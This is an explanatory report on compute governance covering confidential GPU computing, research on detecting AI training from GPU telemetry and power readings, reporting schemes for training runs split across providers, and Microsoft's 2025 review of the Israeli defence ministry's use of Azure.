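CoreWeave could confidently identify who opened the account, signed the order and paid. Normally, the contractor would have done all three. The insurer could appear in a job name, a bucket name, a support message or the address that received the finished model, but only if someone had been careless or had no reason to hide it. These clues can also mislead, because a contractor might reuse a bucket named after a previous client, or train on a public set of insurance claims for a customer in another industry.

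If several such clues pointed to the same company, CoreWeave would have good grounds to ask the contractor about it, but little commercial reason to do so unprompted. Like Equinix, it holds the customer responsible for what the customer's own clients do, so it can enforce its rules without knowing who those clients are. An outside obligation can give a provider a reason to check, as when the neocloud Nscale had to monitor ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary.

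If the order form asked who will own the finished model, CoreWeave would have the insurer's name on file, provided the contractor told the truth. The identity clause that Meta signed would not clearly cover a false answer, because it concerns only the customer and the individuals who use its account. CoreWeave would also need the customer to make a promise about the company it is working for.

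## A GPU with encrypted memory: what the operator still sees

CoreWeave could read most of the clues that might have led it to the insurer, such as a folder name in an error log. A contractor who wanted to hide them could use confidential computing, which isolates a workload from whoever operates the machine and keeps its data encrypted outside the protected parts of the chips. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and traffic on a cable, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the server can normally read the data in memory at that point.

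Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data center GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is the company's fullest account of how the feature works.

### Setting up an encrypted run

The server needs an Intel or AMD processor that can isolate a virtual machine. The operator switches the GPUs into confidential mode and restarts them. The operator's hypervisor then starts the virtual machine and assigns whole GPUs to it, but the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor can't reach. An administrator who copied that memory would get scrambled data.

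The data also needs protection on its way to the GPU. Nvidia's driver runs inside the virtual machine and agrees on a shared key with the GPU's firmware. The driver encrypts each block of data and places it in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies the block, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into its own memory, where hardware barriers block access by the host. Results return the same way. If the processor, firmware and driver support it, Blackwell GPUs can instead encrypt the connection itself, which avoids the extra copying.

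So far the contractor has only the operator's word for this, and the operator could have started an ordinary virtual machine and called it confidential. Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware, lets the tenant check this before sending anything valuable. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory, and no software can read it. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its firmware and settings, and the processor signs a similar report on the virtual machine. A verification service, which Nvidia runs for its own chips, compares the reports with known good values.

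If the values match, a program called a key broker sends the virtual machine the key to the tenant's encrypted files. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this sequence for a company that deploys its model on someone else's servers. The contractor could likewise upload the insurance claims in encrypted form, and only a virtual machine that had passed the check would receive the key.

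The check can also cover the tenant's software. In Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a model provider has to register the fingerprint of the exact system image before the broker releases production keys. That image disables remote login, so even the provider's own engineers can't log in and copy the weights.

Attestation also lets a tenant detect one covert form of monitoring. Nvidia's GPUs have a developer mode that keeps encryption on but opens up the performance counters, which record in detail what the chip is doing. If an operator switched a GPU into that mode, the GPU would fail attestation, but a tenant who skipped the check would not notice.

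### Which readings are left

A bare-metal lessor can normally use the management controller to read how busy a GB200's circuits are in each number format. In confidential mode, Nertney and Mandakolathur write, the GPU closes every path to tenant data and reduces what remains to an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". It also disables the performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what the chip is doing. They do not list which readings count as health. Temperature almost certainly counts, but the power draw of a single GPU might not.

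The operator also loses the readings that come through Nvidia's driver, including most of those on CoreWeave's dashboards. In an operations guide, Nvidia (2025) tells operators not to install the driver on the host, whose operating system normally can't see the GPU. The driver runs only inside the tenant's virtual machine, so the tenant decides whether to share its readings.

Power use is much harder to hide. The server's own power sensors and the colocation host's meters sit outside the GPU, so an operator can still use a hall's power draw to estimate how many GPUs it holds and how much computation they do.

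Encryption also leaves traffic volume and timing exposed. Nvidia encrypts data with a standard method, AES-GCM, which keeps each message the same length and adds a short tag. A 4.8-terabyte checkpoint is therefore still about 4.8 terabytes after encryption, and a lessor that handles the tenant's storage can see one arrive every few hours.

| Information | What the operator sees in confidential mode |
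|---|---|
| Code, training data, weights, prompts and outputs | Nothing readable, provided the tenant also encrypts what leaves the virtual machine |
| Program logs, job names and dataset names | Nothing, if they stay inside the virtual machine |
| GPU utilization and tensor core activity | Only what the tenant passes on |
| GPU health | A reduced set of readings |
| Power draw of the server and the hall | The same as before |
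| Network traffic | Addresses, volume and timing |
| Machines used and for how long | The same as before |
| Customer, contract, invoice and payment | The same as before |

Whether the operator sees job names depends on who runs the scheduler. If the contractor runs its own inside the virtual machines, the operator never sees the name "claims-llm-70b". Nvidia also supports confidential containers, which protect individual programs on a Kubernetes cluster. With these, the operator's Kubernetes system still decides where and when to start each program, so it probably still stores the labels the contractor's engineers typed.

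Nvidia doesn't let tenants share a GPU in this mode, so each GPU's hours belong to one customer. If anything, this makes the operator's usage records cleaner.

### From one GPU to a rack

The number of GPUs that can work together determines which workloads can use this protection. According to the August release notes (Nvidia, 2025), Nvidia's confidential computing software supported one GPU per confidential virtual machine, or eight Hopper GPUs with unencrypted links between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur described eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links that month, but the software did not yet support that configuration. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with a newer driver.

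The Rubin generation extends the protected area to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. That is still small for a frontier training run. Suppose that each Rubin GPU performs ten times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, which is probably generous. At 35 percent of peak speed for 90 days, one rack performs:

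72 × 9.9 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

A training run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would need about five such racks, and traffic between them would have to leave the protected area.

The 2025 documents show a serious obstacle to that. Both list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data straight into a GPU's memory, as unsupported. Without it, data has to pass through the main processor and its encryption steps, which is much slower. Nvidia might have removed this limit for Rubin, but its product page gives no details of training across several racks. Large confidential training runs were at best impractical in 2025, and nothing Nvidia has published shows that they became common in 2026.

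Nvidia's measurements cover only inference. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests of a language model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server, with and without confidential computing. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Only two combinations reached the 98 percent of normal performance that Nvidia advertises.

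The slowdown comes mainly from the traffic between the processor and the GPU, where the encryption happens. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the same on the H100 in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, with little slowdown inside the GPU. Some of them work for Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, so they also had an interest in a low figure. A training run on many servers constantly moves results in and out of the GPUs, so its slowdown could be well above 7.5 percent, but Nvidia has not published a figure.

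### Who used it in 2026

By December 2026 Nvidia was promoting a version called Confidential Bare Metal to AI developers, for use "across cloud, neocloud and enterprise infrastructure". The developer operates and verifies a dedicated server, and the company that supplies it stays outside the protected area. A bare-metal lessor would therefore see even less of the workload.

The large clouds adopted encrypted GPU memory earlier. Microsoft's Azure hypervisor was one of two that Nvidia supported when it released the single-GPU mode for the H100, and Nvidia's product page directs customers to Google Cloud. Among smaller providers, Nvidia names Corvex, an AI cloud company, as a partner. Nvidia gives no figures for how many GPUs run in this mode at any of these companies.

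The customers Nvidia names use encrypted GPU memory to run finished models. Apple is adding Nvidia GPUs to the servers that answer Apple Intelligence requests. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, works with Dell to install its models at customers' sites without exposing the weights. Deepgram does something similar with voice models for regulated industries. Nvidia also designed its reference architecture for inference in buildings the customer controls. An investigator looking for a large training run in 2026 would therefore probably find it on GPUs running without memory encryption, unless the tenant had gone to unusual trouble.

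### Attacks and the operator's position

Researchers have published physical attacks and timing attacks on confidential computing hardware. Chip makers have generally replied that their products do not promise to stop attackers with physical access, and have addressed some of the other attacks through updates or advice to programmers. Nertney and Mandakolathur similarly count software attacks and basic physical attacks as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. This exclusion is a problem for a tenant whose main worry is the operator, because the operator has physical access to the hardware.

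Outsiders also find the system hard to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The paper's security findings were reported to Nvidia before publication.

An attack of this kind would be a strange risk for an ordinary cloud company, because being discovered by a customer would destroy its business. Confidential computing makes it very hard for an administrator to casually read a tenant's data, which is most of the protection a commercial tenant needs. It is a weaker defense against a government with access to the building.

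Encrypted memory does not stop the operator from refusing to start the virtual machine, disconnecting its network or switching off the power. Providers could therefore still act as enforcers, as Heim and colleagues suggest, but they would have less evidence for their decisions.

### Payer and sponsor

Encrypting a run does not hide who paid for it, because the encryption does not cover the account or the invoice. If the contractor had trained its model in confidential mode, CoreWeave would still have the contractor's name and records of its bank transfer and of 250 servers running for 30 days.

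The claim is closer to the truth for the insurer, because confidential computing can hide the folder names, error messages and job names that might have identified it. A sponsor who works through an intermediary therefore gains more from encryption than the intermediary does, because the billing records already identify the intermediary.

The mode can also give the operator a new clue, because every virtual machine has to contact the key broker when it starts and the operator can see the address it contacts. According to Nvidia, the model provider controls the decryption keys. If the insurer insisted on holding the keys to its own claims data, each of the 250 servers might contact an address registered to the insurer on the morning of 3 March. The insurer could avoid this by hiring a security company to run the broker. The operator would then see that company's address, and an investigator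 would have to ask the company for its customer's name.

Nvidia may also have a record of when a GPU started a confidential session, because a tenant who uses Nvidia's verification service sends it evidence signed by that GPU. Tenants can avoid this by checking the evidence with software on their own machines.

### Proving a fact about a run

Nvidia presents attestation as a way for the owners of models and data to check an operator's machine, but a regulator or a neocloud could use the same method to check a tenant's run.

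Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the contractor's run stayed below 10^25 operations. The two agree on a small program that counts the tokens (the pieces of text) the model trains on, and the contractor builds it into the system image. The hardware signs a report that includes the image's fingerprint, so the regulator can confirm that the agreed program was running. At the end, the program signs its total with a key that the report vouches for. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token. If the program counted 4.3 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, the run used:

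6 × 70 × 10^9 × 4.3 × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^24 operations

The regulator learns this total without seeing any insurance claims. The program could reveal less by reporting only that the run stayed under the threshold.

The proof covers only the machines that took part. The contractor could have done half the training on other servers and left them out, and the regulator would need the operator's usage records or power readings to notice. A bug in the counting program could also make the count wrong, since attestation confirms only which program ran. The exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks is more serious here than when the tenant is seeking protection, because a tenant who wants to deceive the regulator may own the servers.

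The signed report identifies the chips and software but not the company that commissioned the work. The contractor could submit the report with a separate statement signed by the insurer. A contractor with something to hide would omit the statement, and the report would still pass every check.

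## Experiments in recognizing training from GPU telemetry

A program that counts tokens inside a confidential virtual machine works only if the tenant agrees to run it. Otherwise, a provider has to judge a job from outside, using records it already keeps. Heim and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024 and called it workload classification. They sort AI jobs by stage: designing a model, training it, refining it on a smaller dataset, and running the finished model. They consider training the most practical stage to monitor because it needs so much computing power.

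Between October 2023 and February 2024, researchers interviewed six commercial providers, large and small. The providers often already collected readings from their clusters and servers to understand customers' jobs and tune their services. Customers can falsify some of a provider's records more easily than others. A customer can give a false name, or change how its job runs so that the server readings look different, though this would probably slow the job. It can hardly alter the provider's record of which machines it rented and for how long, but that record contains the least information about the job.

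Under the proposal, a provider would list the few hardware setups it offers that are large enough to train a frontier model. It would run or simulate known jobs on them and use the results to set thresholds or build a classifier. Customers who wanted one of those setups would prove their identity and declare what they planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with the readings and follow up when the two didn't match or the classifier was unsure.

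In 2024 there was little evidence on how often such a classifier would be wrong. The best came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 jobs on a university computing system. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022) reports more than 95 percent accuracy on that dataset in identifying the type of neural network a job involved, which is a different task from telling training from inference. Users of university systems also have little reason to hide what they run. The operators of these systems mostly track GPUs to plan capacity, as *Monitoring and characterizing GPU usage*, by Weakley, Michael and colleagues, describes at Indiana University.

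Heim and colleagues doubted that these results would carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly created the examples by running the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, and real customers are more varied. They also warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report its suspicions to a regulator. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers on customers who try to evade them.

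### Nine readings and 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June 2026. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that every recent Nvidia data center GPU reports without slowing down: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the computing blocks and the memory, and PCIe traffic in each direction. More detailed monitoring exists, but one tool they cite makes jobs take at least 13 times as long, which no commercial provider would accept.

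They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data center chip with 192 gigabytes. Of these, 867 trained models, including image classifiers, small language models and models of up to 70 billion parameters spread over several GPUs. Another 352 were inference, mostly language models answering prompts. The remaining 185 covered other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, as well as some idle GPUs for comparison.

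Rahman and Tajdari cut each recording into overlapping 30-second snapshots and calculated 166 figures from each, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. They trained a random forest of 400 decision trees on these figures. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a snapshot's figures, and its result counts as one vote on whether the snapshot comes from training.

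They divided the runs into five groups, trained the forest on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. They kept all the snapshots from one run in the same group, because otherwise the forest could have scored well by recognizing runs it had already seen in training.

The forest labeled 98.2 percent of snapshots correctly. It identified 98.9 percent of the training snapshots and mislabeled 3.06 percent of the others as training. Shortening the snapshots to five seconds barely changed the accuracy, so a provider wouldn't need to watch a job for long.

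Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on each of nine GPU models after leaving that model out of the training data, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent every time. But a classifier trained on a single laptop or gaming GPU often scored below 50 percent on data center chips, so a provider would want examples from several kinds of hardware. Unfamiliar workloads were harder to classify than unfamiliar GPUs, with accuracy averaging 97.6 percent when they held out one ordinary workload at a time.

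Rahman and Tajdari also tested a simpler rule based on the number of calculations a job makes for each byte it moves from memory, which tends to be high in training. Of the 286 inference setups they ran on an H100, 101 fell within the range for training. A provider that relied on this ratio alone would wrongly flag about a third of such jobs, so their method had to use changes in the readings over time.

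Power is a useful clue because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. Training can't avoid the extra computation, which determines how to adjust the weights. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy to remain useful even if customers learn to disguise the other signs. But a provider doesn't know how much text a job has processed, and a chatbot can use as much energy as a training run by processing three times as much text.

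### Results on disguised runs

Of the 867 training runs, 421 were attempts to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari worked in five rounds, each time trying new disguises against the current classifier and then retraining it with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier caught. In the middle column, it had learned only from ordinary jobs. In the last column, it had also learned from other disguises but not the one tested, which is closer to the situation of a provider facing a new disguise. Each range covers the disguises within a round.

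| Round | Learned only from ordinary jobs | Learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier built from honest customers' jobs is a poor defense against dishonest ones. Classifiers also trained on other disguises did much better, averaging 95.2 percent on unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2 percent with the fifth round included. In that round, Rahman and Tajdari designed the disguises with full knowledge of the previous classifier, which they compare to a developer stealing the regulator's detection tool and call a disaster scenario for governance. In all five rounds, once the classifier had examples of a particular disguise, it caught every run that used it.

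They conclude that the defender has a structural advantage. The averages partly support this, but a customer hiding a run needs only one disguise that works, so the lowest figure matters more than the mean. But the customer has to find that disguise without being able to test it on the provider's classifier, and a failed attempt might give the provider an example to learn from. A provider that keeps its classifier secret and updates it often is therefore better off than 43 percent suggests, though the study can't show by how much.

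### Limits of the experiment

Rahman and Tajdari used single servers with at most eight GPUs. They expect training across many servers to be even easier to recognize because the servers have to exchange so much data. This is plausible, since disguised runs on several GPUs were among the easiest to catch, but a run above the European Union's threshold uses hundreds of servers or more, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

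The 1,404 runs were also short. Together they took about 65 hours, an average of under three minutes each, while a real training run lasts weeks. Some of the 166 figures describe how a job fills the GPU's memory in its first half-minute, so a provider that starts watching in the middle of a run would not have them.

The researchers chose the jobs themselves, and they list what they left out. The most serious gap for a neocloud is probably inference for many users at once, which is what a commercial chatbot does. They also left out data-processing pipelines and chips from AMD, Google and Huawei. The 3.06 percent false alarm rate depends on the jobs they chose, so a provider with different customers could easily have a rate several times higher or lower.

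Rahman and Tajdari also assume that the readings are genuine. Their tenant controls its own programs but not the machine's operating system, which is roughly the situation on a managed cluster like CoreWeave's. The classifier would be harder to use on bare-metal servers or GPUs in confidential mode, where the tenant controls the driver that normally supplies these readings.

To guard against tampering by tenants or operators, Rahman and Tajdari list three protections: a method of reading the sensors that the operator can't alter, signed transmission of the results, and a check that the monitoring program is unchanged. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead assumes that neither the GPU nor its host is trustworthy, and looks for signs of activity in how quickly the chip responds to test computations. These signals show that a GPU is busy, but not what it is computing.

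An independent power meter can also help reveal disguised jobs. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall. The whole computer drew about 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU's reading during ordinary jobs, but 180 to 230 watts more during some disguised ones. A provider could notice such a gap by comparing GPU readings with its power meters, without inspecting the job.

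### Probes outside the GPU

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of using the GPU's own readings, and recorded the current ten million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings of five seconds each covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier similar to Rahman and Tajdari's separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

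They then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four methods. A classifier trained on three of the methods caught at least 99 percent of the recordings made with the fourth, except in one case, where it caught between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule to detect the moment when a training job updates its weights raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At the largest loss, a customer would need to rent the GPUs for more than three times as long to do the same training, which would show up in the billing records.

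Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the faster probe makes disguise substantially harder. The results are consistent with this, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The two studies used different disguises, and Gargiulo and Kulp give the earlier study's average on unfamiliar disguises as 98.2 percent, when the corresponding figure is 92.2 percent. Someone must also attach the probe to each GPU's cables and protect it from tampering. A colocation host would need the tenant's consent, and a neocloud with 100,000 GPUs would find it expensive.

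Both studies taught a classifier to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that used only recordings of work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. Heim and colleagues similarly suggested that providers check jobs against customers' declarations. Kimpson used a probe on one H200 to record 23.4 hours of declared inference, idle time and training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, including those from five kinds of disguised training for which it had no examples. It also detected all 188 hidden training episodes on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds.

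The method depends on a complete set of recordings that nobody has tampered with. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle GPU, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. That failure is a nuisance but easy to notice. If someone tampers with the recordings, the monitor can miss training without raising any alarm, so whoever relies on it has to supervise the recording. An alarm also means only that a job is unfamiliar, so a neocloud customer who switches to a new model every week would set off alarms that have nothing to do with training.

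The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which sounds very good for a single GPU. If the rate held across 10,000 GPUs with separate monitors, they would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day:

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000

One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a provider could combine the readings of GPUs that work together. But an error rate that is low on a test bench can still produce too many errors to manage in a data center. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in a whole building's power use, but they used only simulated data.

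### Twenty training jobs among a thousand

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common training is among the jobs a provider hosts. Suppose a neocloud runs 1,000 jobs and 20 of them are training. With the error rates from Rahman and Tajdari's test, the classifier correctly flags:

20 × 0.989 ≈ 20

It also flags some of the other 980:

980 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

About 20 of the 50 flags (40 percent) are correct. If the provider reported all of them to a regulator, most of the reports would be about customers who had done no training.

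In the original test, about 97 percent of the snapshots flagged as training did come from training. The classifier's error rates were the same, but more than half of the snapshots came from training, so there were far fewer others to flag by mistake. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 jobs, varying how many of them are training jobs.

| Training jobs per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
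|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 31 | 6% |

If all 20 customers running training used the disguise that worked best in the experiment, the classifier would catch about 9 of them and still wrongly flag 30 others.

A provider can improve these odds by following Heim and colleagues' suggestion to ignore the vast majority of jobs because they are too small to matter. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 jobs use 1,000 GPUs or more, and that all 20 training jobs are among them. The classifier would then wrongly flag about one of the other 30, and about 96 percent of its flags would be right. This assumes that the classifier works as well on 1,000 GPUs as on eight, which is untested.

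The provider could also wait for more evidence. The error rates apply to 30-second snapshots, and a month-long job contains 86,400 of them. A majority vote would eliminate nearly all the errors if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because a simulation that resembles training in one snapshot will often resemble it in later ones. The third option is to require a higher probability before flagging a job, which would miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a sensitive setting and providers a strict one, since providers don't want to accuse paying customers.

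The harm from a false flag depends on how the provider responds. If it emails flagged customers to ask what their jobs are, finding 20 training runs is worth 30 unnecessary emails. If it suspends their accounts, the same 30 errors could ruin the provider's business.

### Runs split among providers

All these experiments examine work in one place. A developer could also divide a run among several providers, either in stages or with all the parts running at once. Suppose that a run needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^26 in the former US executive order, and that five providers each host an equal share:

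1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 5 = 2.4 × 10^25

Each provider could correctly classify its part as training, count the operations accurately and still find that the job was less than a quarter of the reporting threshold. To reach a different conclusion, it would need the other four companies' records, and competitors don't normally show one another their customer accounts.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers whether a provider might notice such training from the amount of data its tenant exchanges with outside addresses. It concludes that this might work but would be difficult unless providers shared information. Large transfers also have ordinary explanations, such as backups or a customer moving its data to a cheaper service.

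Seferis and Fist call the practice "compute structuring", after the way some bank customers break up a large deposit to avoid a report to the authorities. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which would add up each customer's jobs. The reports could use customer identifiers in place of legal names. Their scheme doesn't need a precise classifier. It puts each job into one of three groups based on its total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its servers:

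- A job above all three limits counts as training, as does any job that the customer declares to be training.
- A job above one or two of the limits is "potentially training".
- Anything else is "non-training".

For a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the limit for a single job at around 10^24. Each of the five parts in the example is 24 times that limit, so all five would count as at least potentially training. The central body would then add up the operations from the customer's jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 would mark the customer for inspection.

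The central body would also watch how quickly a customer uses computing power. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that took three years would be out of date by the time it was finished. They count the scheme as a success if it forces a developer to take that long.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguise doesn't work well against such simple limits, because a customer can add other activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs. The argument is sound for total operations, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has no equivalent protection. But a large inference service or climate simulation also exceeds the limits. An honest company that used three clouds for ordinary work could reach 10^26 operations over a year and face an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think only a few companies can afford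 computation on that scale.

They ran no experiment. They reasoned from assumptions, some weaker than others. One is that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model. That may be true of a whole run, but each part of a split run is smaller, so more companies could host one. They conceded that detection would be harder if the parts could be much smaller than the whole. They also said the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently, exchanging hardly any data. They doubted that this would work for the largest models, since the experiments available to them used only four servers.

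The least tested assumption is that providers will share the information. Seferis and Fist say providers do so only partially so far, and they consider the main obstacle political because the large providers operate under different governments. Confidentiality terms like those Meta negotiated with CoreWeave are another obstacle, though a law could override them. Replacing customer names with identifiers wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because someone has to make sure that five providers give the same customer the same identifier.

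*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses how governments might respond if training across small, separately permitted clusters became practical. They could require monitoring of smaller clusters, which would be more intrusive for everyone who runs one, or ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for traffic between the clusters. An internet provider might find a suspicious data flow between two buildings, but would still have to ask the companies in them whose work it was.

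### What a flag identifies

Seferis and Fist add up the jobs of one customer, so their method depends on the provider's customer records being right. If a company paid five contractors to do one part each, and each opened its own account, the central body would have five customers with 2.4 × 10^25 operations each, all below the threshold. To combine them, it would need to know that the same company had hired all five, which is recorded in the consulting agreements.

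Even a perfect classifier would lead CoreWeave only to the contractor that trained the insurer's model. None of the nine readings contains a name, and the GPU would draw the same power and reach the same temperature if the contractor had trained the model for itself. Rahman and Tajdari present this lack of identifying information as an advantage, because a provider can check for training without reading a customer's code or data.

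## Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

Microsoft has given the most detailed public account of a provider checking on a customer without opening the customer's files. In 2025 the company twice reviewed how Israel's Ministry of Defense used Azure, its cloud service. In May it reported finding no evidence that the ministry had used Azure to harm people or had broken the terms of service. In September it reported finding evidence that supported parts of a newspaper investigation, and it disabled some of the ministry's services.

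### What the reporters alleged

The Associated Press published internal Microsoft figures in February 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, a later AP story, they showed that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products rose sharply after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. They also showed that several Azure subscriptions, the accounts Azure uses to group and bill a customer's services, were linked to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit.

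On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and its partner outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call made the more specific allegation that Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls in a separate area of Azure. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* puts the Israeli military data in the Netherlands at 11,500 terabytes by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the army had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

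Microsoft replied that it had never known of anyone using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. After publication, the Israeli military said Microsoft was not working with it to store or process data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in September.

### The two reviews

For the May review, Microsoft (2025) combined an internal inquiry with fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. On August 15, Microsoft announced a second review because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with technical consultants.

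On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote to employees about the second review. His message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), lists the records the reviewers used and describes the evidence in one sentence.

| | Reported in May 2025 | Reported in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | The military used Azure and AI to target civilians or cause harm in Gaza | A military unit used Azure to store calls from mass surveillance |
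| Sources | Employee interviews and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, email and messages, among other records |
| Finding | No evidence of harm or of a breach of terms | Evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services |
| Result | No change announced | Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions and services |

Smith says Microsoft left the ministry's files closed to protect customer privacy: "we do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation." He doesn't claim that Microsoft lacked the technical means to open them. CoreWeave's standard terms, by contrast, would allow it to access customer content in such an investigation. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final report on the matter, adds that neither Covington nor the technical consultants opened the ministry's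 files.

In May Microsoft also said its reviews could not cover how customers use its software on their own servers or other devices, because it cannot see that use. It also cannot see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. These gaps considerably limit the finding of no harm. For example, if an analyst searched recordings on Azure, copied one transcript to an army computer and planned an airstrike there, Microsoft's records might show the download but would contain nothing about the strike.

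### Why the answer changed

Microsoft probably already had the storage figures when it reported in May. Engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were designing the separate area by early 2022, according to +972 Magazine, and Microsoft would have had to measure the storage to bill for it. Microsoft has not said whether the May reviewers looked at those bills.

The August allegation was easier to check because the Guardian named a unit, a country and a type of data, so the next reviewers knew which accounts and correspondence to look for. The May reviewers had been asking whether anyone had used Azure to harm people, which no one can determine from storage bills.

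The people who answered questions in May may also have misled the reviewers. Arab News' *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program*, citing the Guardian, reports that the May finding is understood to have relied on assurances from staff in Israel, and that executives in the United States had come to suspect some of those staff of concealing details of the work with Unit 8200. Microsoft has not confirmed this. Documents alone could also have misled a reviewer, because the summaries of a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander didn't mention Palestinians.

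The two findings don't formally contradict each other, since harming people and storing their calls are different things. But in May Microsoft also said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. That statement is hard to defend after September, and Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew it in its final report.

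A provider's finding of "no evidence" is fairly weak if the provider did not look at content, because the bills would look much the same whether the files held intercepted calls or the army's payroll archive.

### What usage figures can confirm

Reporters often describe the 11,500 terabytes as 200 million hours of calls, but the hours come from a conversion:

11,500 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (200 × 10^6 hours) ≈ 57.5 megabytes per hour

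That is about 128 kilobits per second, a common rate for music files. Mobile networks often carry speech at around 12 kilobits per second, and at that rate the same space would hold about 2 billion hours. It would also hold about 2,400 training checkpoints of 4.8 terabytes each. +972 Magazine cautions that nobody can tell how much of the data belongs to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft. Some later coverage omits this caution, including Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026), which treats the whole amount as the unit's recordings.

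The storage figure is still useful for testing an allegation. Suppose that 500 Azure customers each store more than 10,000 terabytes and that one of them is storing intercepted calls. From the storage bills alone, a reviewer would have 500 names and no good reason to pick one. Once a newspaper names the customer and the country, the reviewer can check a single account. If the ministry had stored almost nothing in the Netherlands, that would have been strong evidence against the Guardian's story. It had stored a lot there, which gives the story some support.

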